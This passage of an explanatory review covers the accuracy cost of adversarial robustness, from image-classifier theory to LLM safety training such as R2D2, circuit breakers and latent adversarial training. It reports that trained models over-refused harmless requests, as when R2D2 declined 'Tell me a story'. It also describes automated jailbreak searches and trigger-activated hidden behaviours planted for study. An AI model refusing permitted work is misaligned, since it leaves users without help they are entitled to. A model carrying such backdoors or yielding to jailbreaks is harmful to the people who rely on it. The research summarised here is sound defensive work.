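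People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, since they recognise a cat with or without a faint pattern over it. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, a robust network could match human accuracy and still be less accurate than the best ordinary network.

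### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary, where its answer changes. The split is true by definition and implies no conflict between the two, since a classifier could have zero error of both kinds if the classes were far enough apart.

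Zhang and colleagues showed a conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness using points spread evenly along a line, with labels that alternate in stripes as wide as the attacker's reach. The perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% error with or without an attack. The conflict is unavoidable here because moving a point can change its true label, not only the classifier's answer.

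Their training method, TRADES, turns the split into a loss function:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term rewards the right label y on the unaltered image x. The second penalises differences between the network's outputs for x and for its attacked version x′. Mądry and colleagues had instead compared the output for x′ with the true label y. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for a small network on CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of about 8/255.

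| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

*From Zhang and colleagues, in per cent, under a 20-round attack.*

As the weight rises, the model loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 added 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, with an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

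A curve like this describes one method on one network, so it doesn't show the limit of what is possible. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% of the earlier network from Mądry and colleagues. The theory behind TRADES doesn't show a limit for photographs either. It gives an upper bound on robust error that holds for any data. Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound can't be tightened in general, because some data distribution comes arbitrarily close to it, but they did not show that photographs do.

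### Losses that come from too little data

In other tasks an accurate and robust classifier exists, but finding it takes more examples than ordinary training needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, on opposite sides of zero. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy: the classifier checks whether a new point lies on the same side as the example. To resist an attacker who can move each coordinate by ε, any method needs about

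ε² · √d examples

up to constant factors and a logarithm of d. With fewer, the expected robust error is about one half, no better than always giving the same answer. With enough, simply averaging the examples gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error, and therefore at most 1% ordinary error. So in this task a developer with enough data loses almost nothing.

Larger images require more data. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet photograph, cropped to the usual 224 pixels square, has about 150,000, so √d is seven times larger for ImageNet. The constants are unknown, so this can't be converted into an actual number of photographs.

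Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the same shortage when they adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10. The network classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its size was evidently not the problem, because it had learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack.

They also found an exception that may explain why handwritten digits are so easy to defend. When every feature is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no more than ordinary training does, because rounding undoes any small change. Pixels in MNIST are mostly close to black or white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness known at the time against a moderate attacker.

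Later work has continued to emphasize data. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) adds that robust models need more parameters as well, since a function whose output changes slowly with its input takes a larger network to fit. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, based on work with classifiers whose output can't change faster than their input. For such classifiers, a tester can calculate a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy instead of relying on attacks. One of the best recent CIFAR-10 networks used 500 million images, which also suggests that the amount of data matters.

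These results explain why robust accuracy is hard to reach, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that this drop can occur even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust and every label is correct.

In a small example of their argument, a program predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features, and the true weights are 1, 0 and 2. Its only training example has the features (0, 0, 1) and the value 2, which determines the third weight but not the other two. The program chooses the smallest weights that fit, as many training methods do, so it sets both to 0. A second, correct example with features (1, 1, 0) and value 1 is then added, standing in for the altered inputs that adversarial training adds. The smallest weights that fit are now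 ½, ½ and 2, so the first weight is closer to its true value but the second is further from it. If the second feature varies much more than the first in the test data, with an average square of 10 rather than 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

The extra example was correct but gave only partial information, and the preference for small weights led to a poor estimate of the rest. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the harm disappears once the examples cover every direction in which the features can vary.

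Experiments on this point seem to disagree. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when images were few, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when there were more. Both results could be parts of one curve. Min and colleagues, in a 2020 result that Raghunathan and colleagues cite, proved for simple tasks that with a weak attacker the gap in clean accuracy first widens and then closes as data increase. If the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer, the gap never closes.

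### Robust self-training

Robust self-training uses unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. The developer proceeds in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, rewarding it for matching the labels on unaltered images and for keeping the same answers under attack.

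The ordinary classifier's labels keep the new network close to what ordinary training would have learned. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear prediction with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting predictor's ordinary error is no higher than the ordinary predictor's, and its robust error equals its ordinary error.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images and a wide network.

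| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

*From Raghunathan and colleagues, in per cent, at 8/255 under a 20-round attack.*

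Robust self-training beat plain adversarial training on both measures, but its matched baseline is the ordinary network that saw the same unlabelled images. Compared with that network, the capability loss is 4.6 points with adversarial training and 6.7 with TRADES. Without the extra images, the losses were 7.9 and 11.2 points, so the unlabelled data removed about two fifths of the loss in each case. The rest may come from having only 500,000 images, from imperfect labels or from a real conflict between robustness and capability, and the experiment can't separate these.

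Training for some kinds of robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy, even without extra data. When the attacker could only rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, training on the worst of ten such changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Ordinary photographs are sometimes tilted or off-centre, so training on such images improves both.

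### Whether real classes lie far enough apart

A conflict like the one in the striped example requires classes within the attacker's reach of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked four image datasets for this by finding the nearest image of a different class to each image. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, or 54 steps out of 255, while the usual attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps. The smallest minimum among the four datasets was 0.094, in photographs of house numbers, which is still three times the attacker's limit. That figure excludes three of the dataset's 73,257 examples, which were noisy or had a duplicate with a different label.

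If the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust. It assigns each image to the class with the closest possible member. An altered cat image, for example, is still less than r from its original, which is a cat, and more than r from every possible image in the other classes.

That classifier requires images of every possible cat. A program with 50,000 training images can measure distances only to those, and a new cat image may well be closer to a training image of a dog than to any of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on finite datasets don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on all the images the datasets represent. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes are at least too rare to show up in the test sets.

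The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they look, because a dataset drawn from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker can move each feature of an input by at most 0.06. Yet no classifier for that task can be both very accurate and very robust. The distance between the inputs comes from noise, which carries no information about the class. Similarly, two photographs can be far apart because their backgrounds differ.

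Yang and colleagues have better evidence that training methods cause part of the loss. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, with and without an attack. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Adding it to TRADES and robust self-training narrowed these gaps and raised both clean and robust accuracy, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

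Wrong labels may account for some of the loss too. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a network that fits this label must treat a small region around the photograph as "dog", and an attacker can then push nearby, correctly labelled cats into that region with small changes. A smoother network calls the mislabelled photograph a cat, which lowers its clean accuracy if the test set repeats the mistake. Developers can correct such labels or use adversarial pruning, which deletes training examples until the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues found very few near-identical images with different labels, although their search would miss a mislabelled image with no near-duplicate. The example of Raghunathan and colleagues also shows that a loss can arise without wrong labels.

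### Which losses more data could remove

| Cause of the loss | Assumption behind it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but fragile patterns | The attacker can reverse patterns that hold information found nowhere else | Only a weaker attacker |
| Classes within reach of each other | An allowed change can alter the true answer | Only a weaker attacker |
| Too simple a model | No model of the chosen type is both accurate and robust | A more flexible model |
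| Too few examples | An accurate and robust classifier exists, but the data don't single it out | More data, or a method that uses them better |
| Wrong labels | The network has to fit mistakes | Correct labels |

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the third proposed cause to Nakkiran (2019), but they doubt that it applies to modern networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

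Several of these causes probably apply to photographs. More images, unlabelled images and better training have reduced the loss, so much of it came from causes that developers can remove. But the second cause also seems to be present at 8/255, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images invalid after an attack. Nobody knows how much clean accuracy a network loses by training on images like these. No theorem gives a minimum loss for photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution they come from, so theory has not proved that the loss is unavoidable.

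### Defining the cost for language models

All of these theorems depend on an exact limit on what the attacker may do, such as 8/255. A chat assistant has no obvious equivalent, since users can type anything. Two papers from 2026 try to define the capability lost to safety measures in other ways.

Young puts a number on the overlap between safety and a model's abilities, treated as directions in a space of d dimensions. Safety training shifts the model's representation by a limited distance B. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of the safety direction (which has length 1) that lies in the space spanned by the ability directions, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the developer insists that no ability may change, the largest possible gain in safety is

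B · √(1 − τ)

When the overlap τ is 0.1, the developer can still get 95% of the full gain without a tradeoff, and when τ is 0.5, about 71%. Chance overlap between safety and m unrelated abilities averages m/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 abilities in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.024, which reduces the gain available without a tradeoff by roughly 1%. Young expects the overlap that remains in large models to affect persuasive writing and chemistry, but not arithmetic and translation.

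The tax rate τ measures how strongly safety and an ability interact, but not whether the ability suffers, because squaring removes the sign. When the two point in exactly the same direction, τ is 1, and Young describes this as a case where any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. In Young's own equations, however, the two then rise together, and a loss occurs only when the directions oppose each other.

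Young's proofs also assume that the directions stay fixed, that training changes the model only a little and that only an average over inputs matters. The last assumption excludes attacks, and Young expects models to lose more capability when they must stay safe under attack. The theory fits several published findings, but Young warns that other theories with a similar adjustable quantity would fit them too.

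Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines an "alignment burden" instead. It is the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The resource may be the number of failures to correct, the training effort or the capability lost. The last of these is capability cost with the level of protection held constant, which is what a test of the claim that the cost falls over time requires. Canale assumes that the burden for each risk follows

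burden = a · N^α

where N is the size or capability of the model. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent α below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of it, and an exponent above 1 means a growing share.

Canale proves that when several burdens of this form add up, the risk with the highest exponent eventually dominates, and a curve fitted to small models underestimates the growth at larger sizes. Both results depend on the assumed formula, and Canale doesn't offer them as forecasts.

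The paper includes measurements, with analysis plans registered in advance. One analysis uses public data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained text classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. On a spam-detection task, the computing needed to cut the attacker's success rate to 10% grew as model size to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The defence used about 0.3% as much computing as the original training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The smaller models had more rounds of training, which may have lowered the exponent. No model reached the 10% target after training on a weaker attack.

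The other measurement used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for training the models to stop choosing false answers and 0.48 for training them out of risky stated preferences, such as seeking power. Both exponents were higher when Canale left out the smaller models, so the advantage of size may fade near the top of the range. For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, the exponent was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a trigger phrase. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size tested. When the training left out the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of five models.

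Both studies measured training effort and only put a limit on lost capability. A model met the target only if its accuracy on ordinary inputs or general knowledge stayed within 2 points of its starting value. The smallest Qwen model broke that limit so often that it met the targets for false answers and risky preferences in only one of six runs, which fits the losses that Bai and colleagues found in small assistants. The models that passed could have lost anywhere from nothing to nearly 2 points.

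## Language models trained to keep refusing under attack

An attacker can fool a text classifier by swapping words, much as changing pixels can fool an image classifier. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) defended two kinds of text classifier, one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative and one that judged whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could replace every word with a similar one, so a typical review had about 10³¹ allowed versions.

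Searching these for the worst version at each training step would have been too slow, so Jia and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the loss instead. For every number inside the network, their program works out the lowest and highest value that any allowed substitution could produce, and it carries these ranges forward layer by layer to the loss. Training then minimises

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper limit on the loss

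where κ sets how much robustness counts. On the film reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 75% and clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. On the sentence pairs, accuracy under attack rose from about 41% to 75% and clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%.

The robust review classifier got only 86% of its training reviews right, which is worse than the ordinary classifier did on reviews it had never seen. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. More data greatly improved image classifiers, but it probably wouldn't have closed this gap, since the network couldn't fit the data it already had. Jia and colleagues thought that better optimisation or tighter limits might close it.

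### R2D2 and the requests it refused

A chat assistant writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the attacker wants a particular harmful answer and the developer wants a refusal. A model that refused every request would meet the developer's aim, so every method of this kind also needs some way to keep the model useful.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) collected 510 harmful requests and used them to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. Within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models resisted the attacks no better than smaller ones. This agrees with the finding in *Safetywashing* that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with general capability.

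Their own training method is called R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. It uses an automated attack that searches for wording that makes a model more likely to give a chosen harmful answer. One search took 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, far too long to start afresh at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them as the model changes:

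1. Pick 8 prompts from the pool and improve them with five steps of the search against the current model.
2. Adjust the model's weights to lower the loss given below.
3. After every 50 rounds, reset a fifth of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

The loss has three parts:

loss = −log(1 − P(harmful answer)) − log P(refusal) + ordinary loss on harmless conversations

The first two parts apply to the attacked prompts, where they lower the probability of the harmful answer and raise the probability of one fixed refusal sentence. The third part is meant to keep the model useful.

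Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B, an open model, for 16 hours on eight chips. The attack used in training then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which was among the most robust open models. R2D2 helped less against attacks that worked differently. On MT-Bench, which grades a model's conversation out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral's own assistant scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that R2D2 preserves general performance.

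The half-point loss depends heavily on the baseline. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, scored the same Mistral assistant at 7.60, which makes the loss 1.6 points, or 21%, though their text puts it at "over 8%". A closer baseline is Zephyr 7B, an assistant built from the same raw model with much of the same code. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, scored Zephyr at 7.28 and the R2D2 model at 5.74. Some of that 1.5-point gap may come from Zephyr's additional training on preferences between answers, which the R2D2 model did not have.

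Xhonneux and colleagues found a much larger loss on harmless requests. They gave Zephyr and the R2D2 model 40 of them, such as "Tell me a story" and a request to explain how to bake a chocolate cake. Zephyr answered all 40, and the R2D2 model answered 17. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the R2D2 model did slightly better than Zephyr, with 61.7% against 60.3%.

The exam score didn't show this because testers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that indicate a user is speaking to the model. Safety tests do use the template, so the two scores measure the model under different conditions. With the template on, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr refused none. The harmful requests in R2D2's training data were mostly commands, and the model also learned to refuse harmless requests phrased that way. It refused "Tell me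 a story" but answered when the user asked politely whether it could tell one.

### Training on shifted word vectors

A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, its word vector. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these vectors directly. They use the same kind of gradient search that adversarial training uses on images, with ten steps and a limit on how far each vector may move. The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to real text, but models trained on them also resisted attacks written in words.

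Their first method, CAT, minimises

−log P(refusal) + log P(harmful answer) − log P(good answer to a harmless request)

The first two terms use shifted vectors and the third uses unaltered text. The second term can fall without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that when it dominated, the model stopped answering harmless requests, so they made further decreases below a threshold count for almost nothing. They also trained on seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

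CAPO, their other method, uses no harmless examples. It compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h measures how much more strongly the trained model under attack prefers the refusal to the harmful answer than the original model did without an attack. The loss is lowest when h equals its target, 1/(2β), and rises if h goes higher, so the training does not reward extreme refusal.

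CAT and CAPO take far less compute than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues count 234,000 passes through the network for CAT, 552,960 for CAPO and 166 million for R2D2. The R2D2 figure assumes 2,000 training steps, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, so the true difference is probably smaller.

"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" tested its methods on five open assistants with 2 to 7 billion parameters. MMLU scores fell by 0.2 to 3.6 points, and MT-Bench scores by 0.2 to 1.8 out of 10. Part of the loss may have nothing to do with the attacks. Phi-3-mini, a small model, lost 4.1 points on MMLU and became no more robust when trained on the CAPO objective without attacks, while the version trained with attacks lost 2.2. Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, lost 0.1 points without attacks and 1.4 with them. The extra training itself therefore seems to account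 for the loss on Phi-3-mini, while the attacks seem to account for the loss on Gemma.

Developers can choose how much usefulness to give up. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different attack limits and values of β. The results ranged from very robust models with no usefulness left to less robust models that scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU.

### Training on shifted activations

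Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the network, where layers tend to represent broader features than single words. Their attacker shifts the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, at four layers spaced through the network. The shift makes a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely, and the developer trains the model to do the reverse while the shift is in place.

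To keep the model useful, the researchers penalized any change in its predictions on ordinary conversations. This resembles Ouyang and colleagues' fix for RLHF, since both keep the model close to what it could already do. Training the model on good answers instead, as the researchers did with Llama 2, generally worked less well.

On Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone provided most of the protection against the attack used in R2D2. Without any attacks during training, it cut that attack's success from 19.7% to 3.9%, and MMLU stayed at about 64%. Adding attacks on both word vectors and activations to the training cut the success rate to 0.9% and lowered MMLU by 2.6 points, to 61.3%. Training with these attacks made a bigger difference when another language model rewrote the request to get past the refusal. Refusal training alone raised the success of that method from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the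 full training cut it to 3.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones. Llama 3 answered all of them before this training and 99.8% afterwards. The researchers identified refusals by typical refusal phrases, so an evasive or useless reply without one would have counted as an answer. On Llama 2 7B, the full method lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 97.6% to 96.2% and the MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 5.86 out of 10.

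They also used the method to remove hidden behaviours planted in a model, without knowing what triggered them. Here the matched baseline is the same training without the shifted activations. In nine of ten comparisons, the shifts lowered MMLU scores by half a point to one point. In the tenth, they lowered the score by 2.3 points, although the paper's summary of these results gives the loss as less than one point.

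### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues don't train the model to say no. They change what happens inside it once it starts to produce something harmful. Their training data consist of harmful text and a "retain set" of text that the model should handle as before. The loss is

c₁ · max(0, cos(a, a′)) on harmful text + c₂ · |a − a′| on retained text

where a stands for the original model's activations and a′ for those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text towards directions unrelated to the ones the original model used, and the second holds the rest in place. The weight c₁ starts high and falls while c₂ rises from zero, until they are equal at the end. A user who gets past the model's refusals then tends to receive incoherent text.

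Circuit breakers defend a model's outputs, so they don't need to anticipate the attacker's wording. Zou and colleagues point out that this goal is narrower than the one for image classifiers. No image label is harmful in itself, and a robust classifier has to protect every label against every small change, while a chat assistant only has to avoid writing a limited range of things. This may be why the benchmark losses are much smaller. Even when an attacker altered the pictures shown to a model that accepts images, circuit breakers cut its compliance with harmful requests by 84%, and its scores on two tests of visual ability stayed within 0.5% of the original. A prompt instruction to avoid harmful answers lowered one of those scores by 3.3%.

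On text, the average success rate across ten kinds of test, nine of them attacks, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for the Mistral assistant and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Both models' MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1.

Zou and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The share refused rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3, even though the retain set included harmless requests that sound dangerous, which were meant to prevent this. Llama 3's retain set also included examples of correct refusals, and leaving these out made the model more robust but less capable.

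A simpler method protected the models almost as well. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the unaltered model's activations and stop any answer that looked harmful, and set its threshold so that it wrongly refused about as many WildChat requests as the circuit breakers did. Across five settings, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 6.8% of the time with the best such classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so the real gap is probably wider.

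### The scores side by side

| Method | Model | Knowledge test, % | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Harmless requests answered, % | Success of the automated attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Zephyr 7B | 60.3 → 61.7 | 7.28 → 5.74 | 100 → 42.5 | 75 → 0 |
| CAT | Zephyr 7B | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 | 75 → 5 |
| CAT | Mistral 7B | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 | 87.5 → 17.5 |
| CAT | Llama 2 7B | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 | 42.5 → 5 |
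| CAT | Phi-3-mini | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 | 25 → 5 |
| CAPO | Phi-3-mini | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5 → 90 | 25 → 0 |
| CAT | Gemma 2B | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 5 |
| CAPO | Gemma 2B | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 17.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | 63.8 → 61.3 | 8.39 → 8.29 | 100 → 99.8 | 19.7 → 0.9 |
| Circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | 65.4 → 65.4 | 7.60 → 7.53 | 98.0 → 96.6 | 88.7 → 11.2 |
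| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | 68.8 → 68.3 | 8.05 → 8.00 | 97.8 → 93.8 | 44.5 → 2.5 |

*Each cell gives the score before and after. The first eight rows are from Xhonneux and colleagues, the ninth from Sheshadri and colleagues and the last two from Zou and colleagues. The knowledge test is MMLU, except in the last two rows, which average six tests including MMLU. The attack is the one used to train R2D2.*

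The teams used different harmless requests, different ways of judging attacks and, for Mistral, different versions of the model, so comparisons within a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Xhonneux and colleagues label the Zephyr row as CAPO, but their list of training settings includes only CAT for that model. The 99% in that row can't be exact, because they used 40 requests and each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

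In three rows of the table, the MMLU score changes little but the model refuses many more harmless requests, so the MMLU score alone would hide most of the loss. R2D2 gained 1.4 points on MMLU, but its rate of answering harmless requests fell by 57.5 points. CAT lowered Phi-3-mini's MMLU score by 2.1 points, and the model went from refusing 1 of 40 harmless requests to refusing 14. Circuit breakers lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by half a point and nearly tripled its refusals of harmless requests.

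Refusals that don't show up on one test can show up on another. Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all the harmless commands but refused 217 of the 5,700 MMLU questions when the chat template was on. Phi-3-mini with CAT refused a third of the commands but only 20 of the MMLU questions. A developer who wants to know how much usefulness a model has lost needs both kinds of test, and preferably requests from real users too.

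Every model in the table has at most 8 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that assistant training hurt models of this size but not larger ones, so some of these losses might shrink or disappear at 70 billion parameters or more. Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to find out.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

During 2024, the drop in conversation test scores shrank from about 1.5 points with R2D2 to 0.1 points or less with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training on newer models. Wrong refusals also became less common, but they didn't go away.

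Later work has focused on making the training stronger, reducing the computing it needs, and explaining why it works. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two results from 2025. MixAT adds some attacks written in real text to the shifted vectors and takes about as long to run as CAT or CAPO. Fu and colleagues found theoretical and practical evidence that training against short attacks protects a model against much longer ones, whose length can grow as the square of the length used in training. If that holds widely, developers can protect a model with far less computing than an attacker uses.

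*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* notes that without harmless data, continuous adversarial training collapses into refusing safe prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) writes the general training problem as a sum of two losses, one for responding harmlessly under the worst attack and one for retaining the original model's usefulness. This two-part objective has lasted from R2D2 into 2026, which suggests that robustness and usefulness are still in tension but doesn't show how large the capability cost now is.

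### Reports of better refusal without the loss

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, and it scored higher than the original on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and on the knowledge tests (71.9% against 68.8%), so it became both safer and more capable. But Cygnet had more than one kind of extra training, and a model with all of that training except the circuit breakers, which would be the matched baseline, might have scored higher still. The main comparison of wrong refusals also leaves Cygnet out.

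In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about the rules before replying. Their o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than the earlier GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. This is plausible, because a model that can work out what a request is for should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But the two models differ in much besides their safety training, so measuring the capability cost would require comparing o1 with the same model trained without the safety rules, on mathematics and programming as well as on refusals.

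Longer reasoning can also make models more robust without adversarial training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI let reasoning models think for longer while under attack. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. There were exceptions, including requests where the safety rules were open to interpretation. The model's weights stay the same, so it loses no knowledge. But longer reasoning uses more computing and makes users wait longer, even on harmless requests, unless the system can tell in advance which requests need the extra thought.

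## Safety training of reasoning models, before and after

Reasoning models score well in mathematics and science because they write out long chains of reasoning. Safety training that changes how a model reasons about dangerous requests could also change how it reasons about geometry problems. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models before and after safety training, and the worst losses were larger than those Ouyang and colleagues had found in GPT-3.

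### A thousand refusals, five passes

The experiment is a simplified version of how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, with reasoning training first and safety training afterwards. Huang and colleagues downloaded three models that had already been trained to reason, so they only had to do the safety training. All three have 32 billion parameters and started as the same ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-Instruct, but they learned to reason from different data. The main model in the experiment is s1.1-32B.

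The team compared two sets of safety data, each with 1,000 harmful requests and an example response to each:

- In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the model's working is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- In their sample from SafeChain, a dataset by Jiang and colleagues, the model reasons about the request for several paragraphs before it refuses.

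Each run went through its 1,000 examples five times and adjusted all of the model's parameters. On eight chips this took about 10 minutes with the short refusals and 15 with the long ones. Huang and colleagues then tested the models' reasoning on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems). They also sent each model 1,000 new harmful requests and used another model to count the harmful answers.

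| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After safety training, short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After safety training, long refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

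*From Huang and colleagues, in per cent.*

Reasoning training made the assistant much better at mathematics and more than three times as likely to give a harmful answer. Training on short refusals almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it also lowered the model's average score below the original assistant's, so the model lost everything it had gained from reasoning training. Training on long refusals lowered the average by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers, which were still nearly twice as common as in the original assistant.

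Huang and colleagues tested the other two models on GPQA and the harmful requests. The model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output fell from 55.56% to 40.40% on GPQA after training on short refusals, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3%. After training on long refusals, it lost only 1.01 points on GPQA but still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time. The third model, LIMO-32B, fell from 49.49% to 34.85% on GPQA with short refusals, and its harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 1.2%. With long refusals, it fell to 41.41% on GPQA and became no safer, giving harmful answers 30.5% of the time.

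### How much the experiment can show

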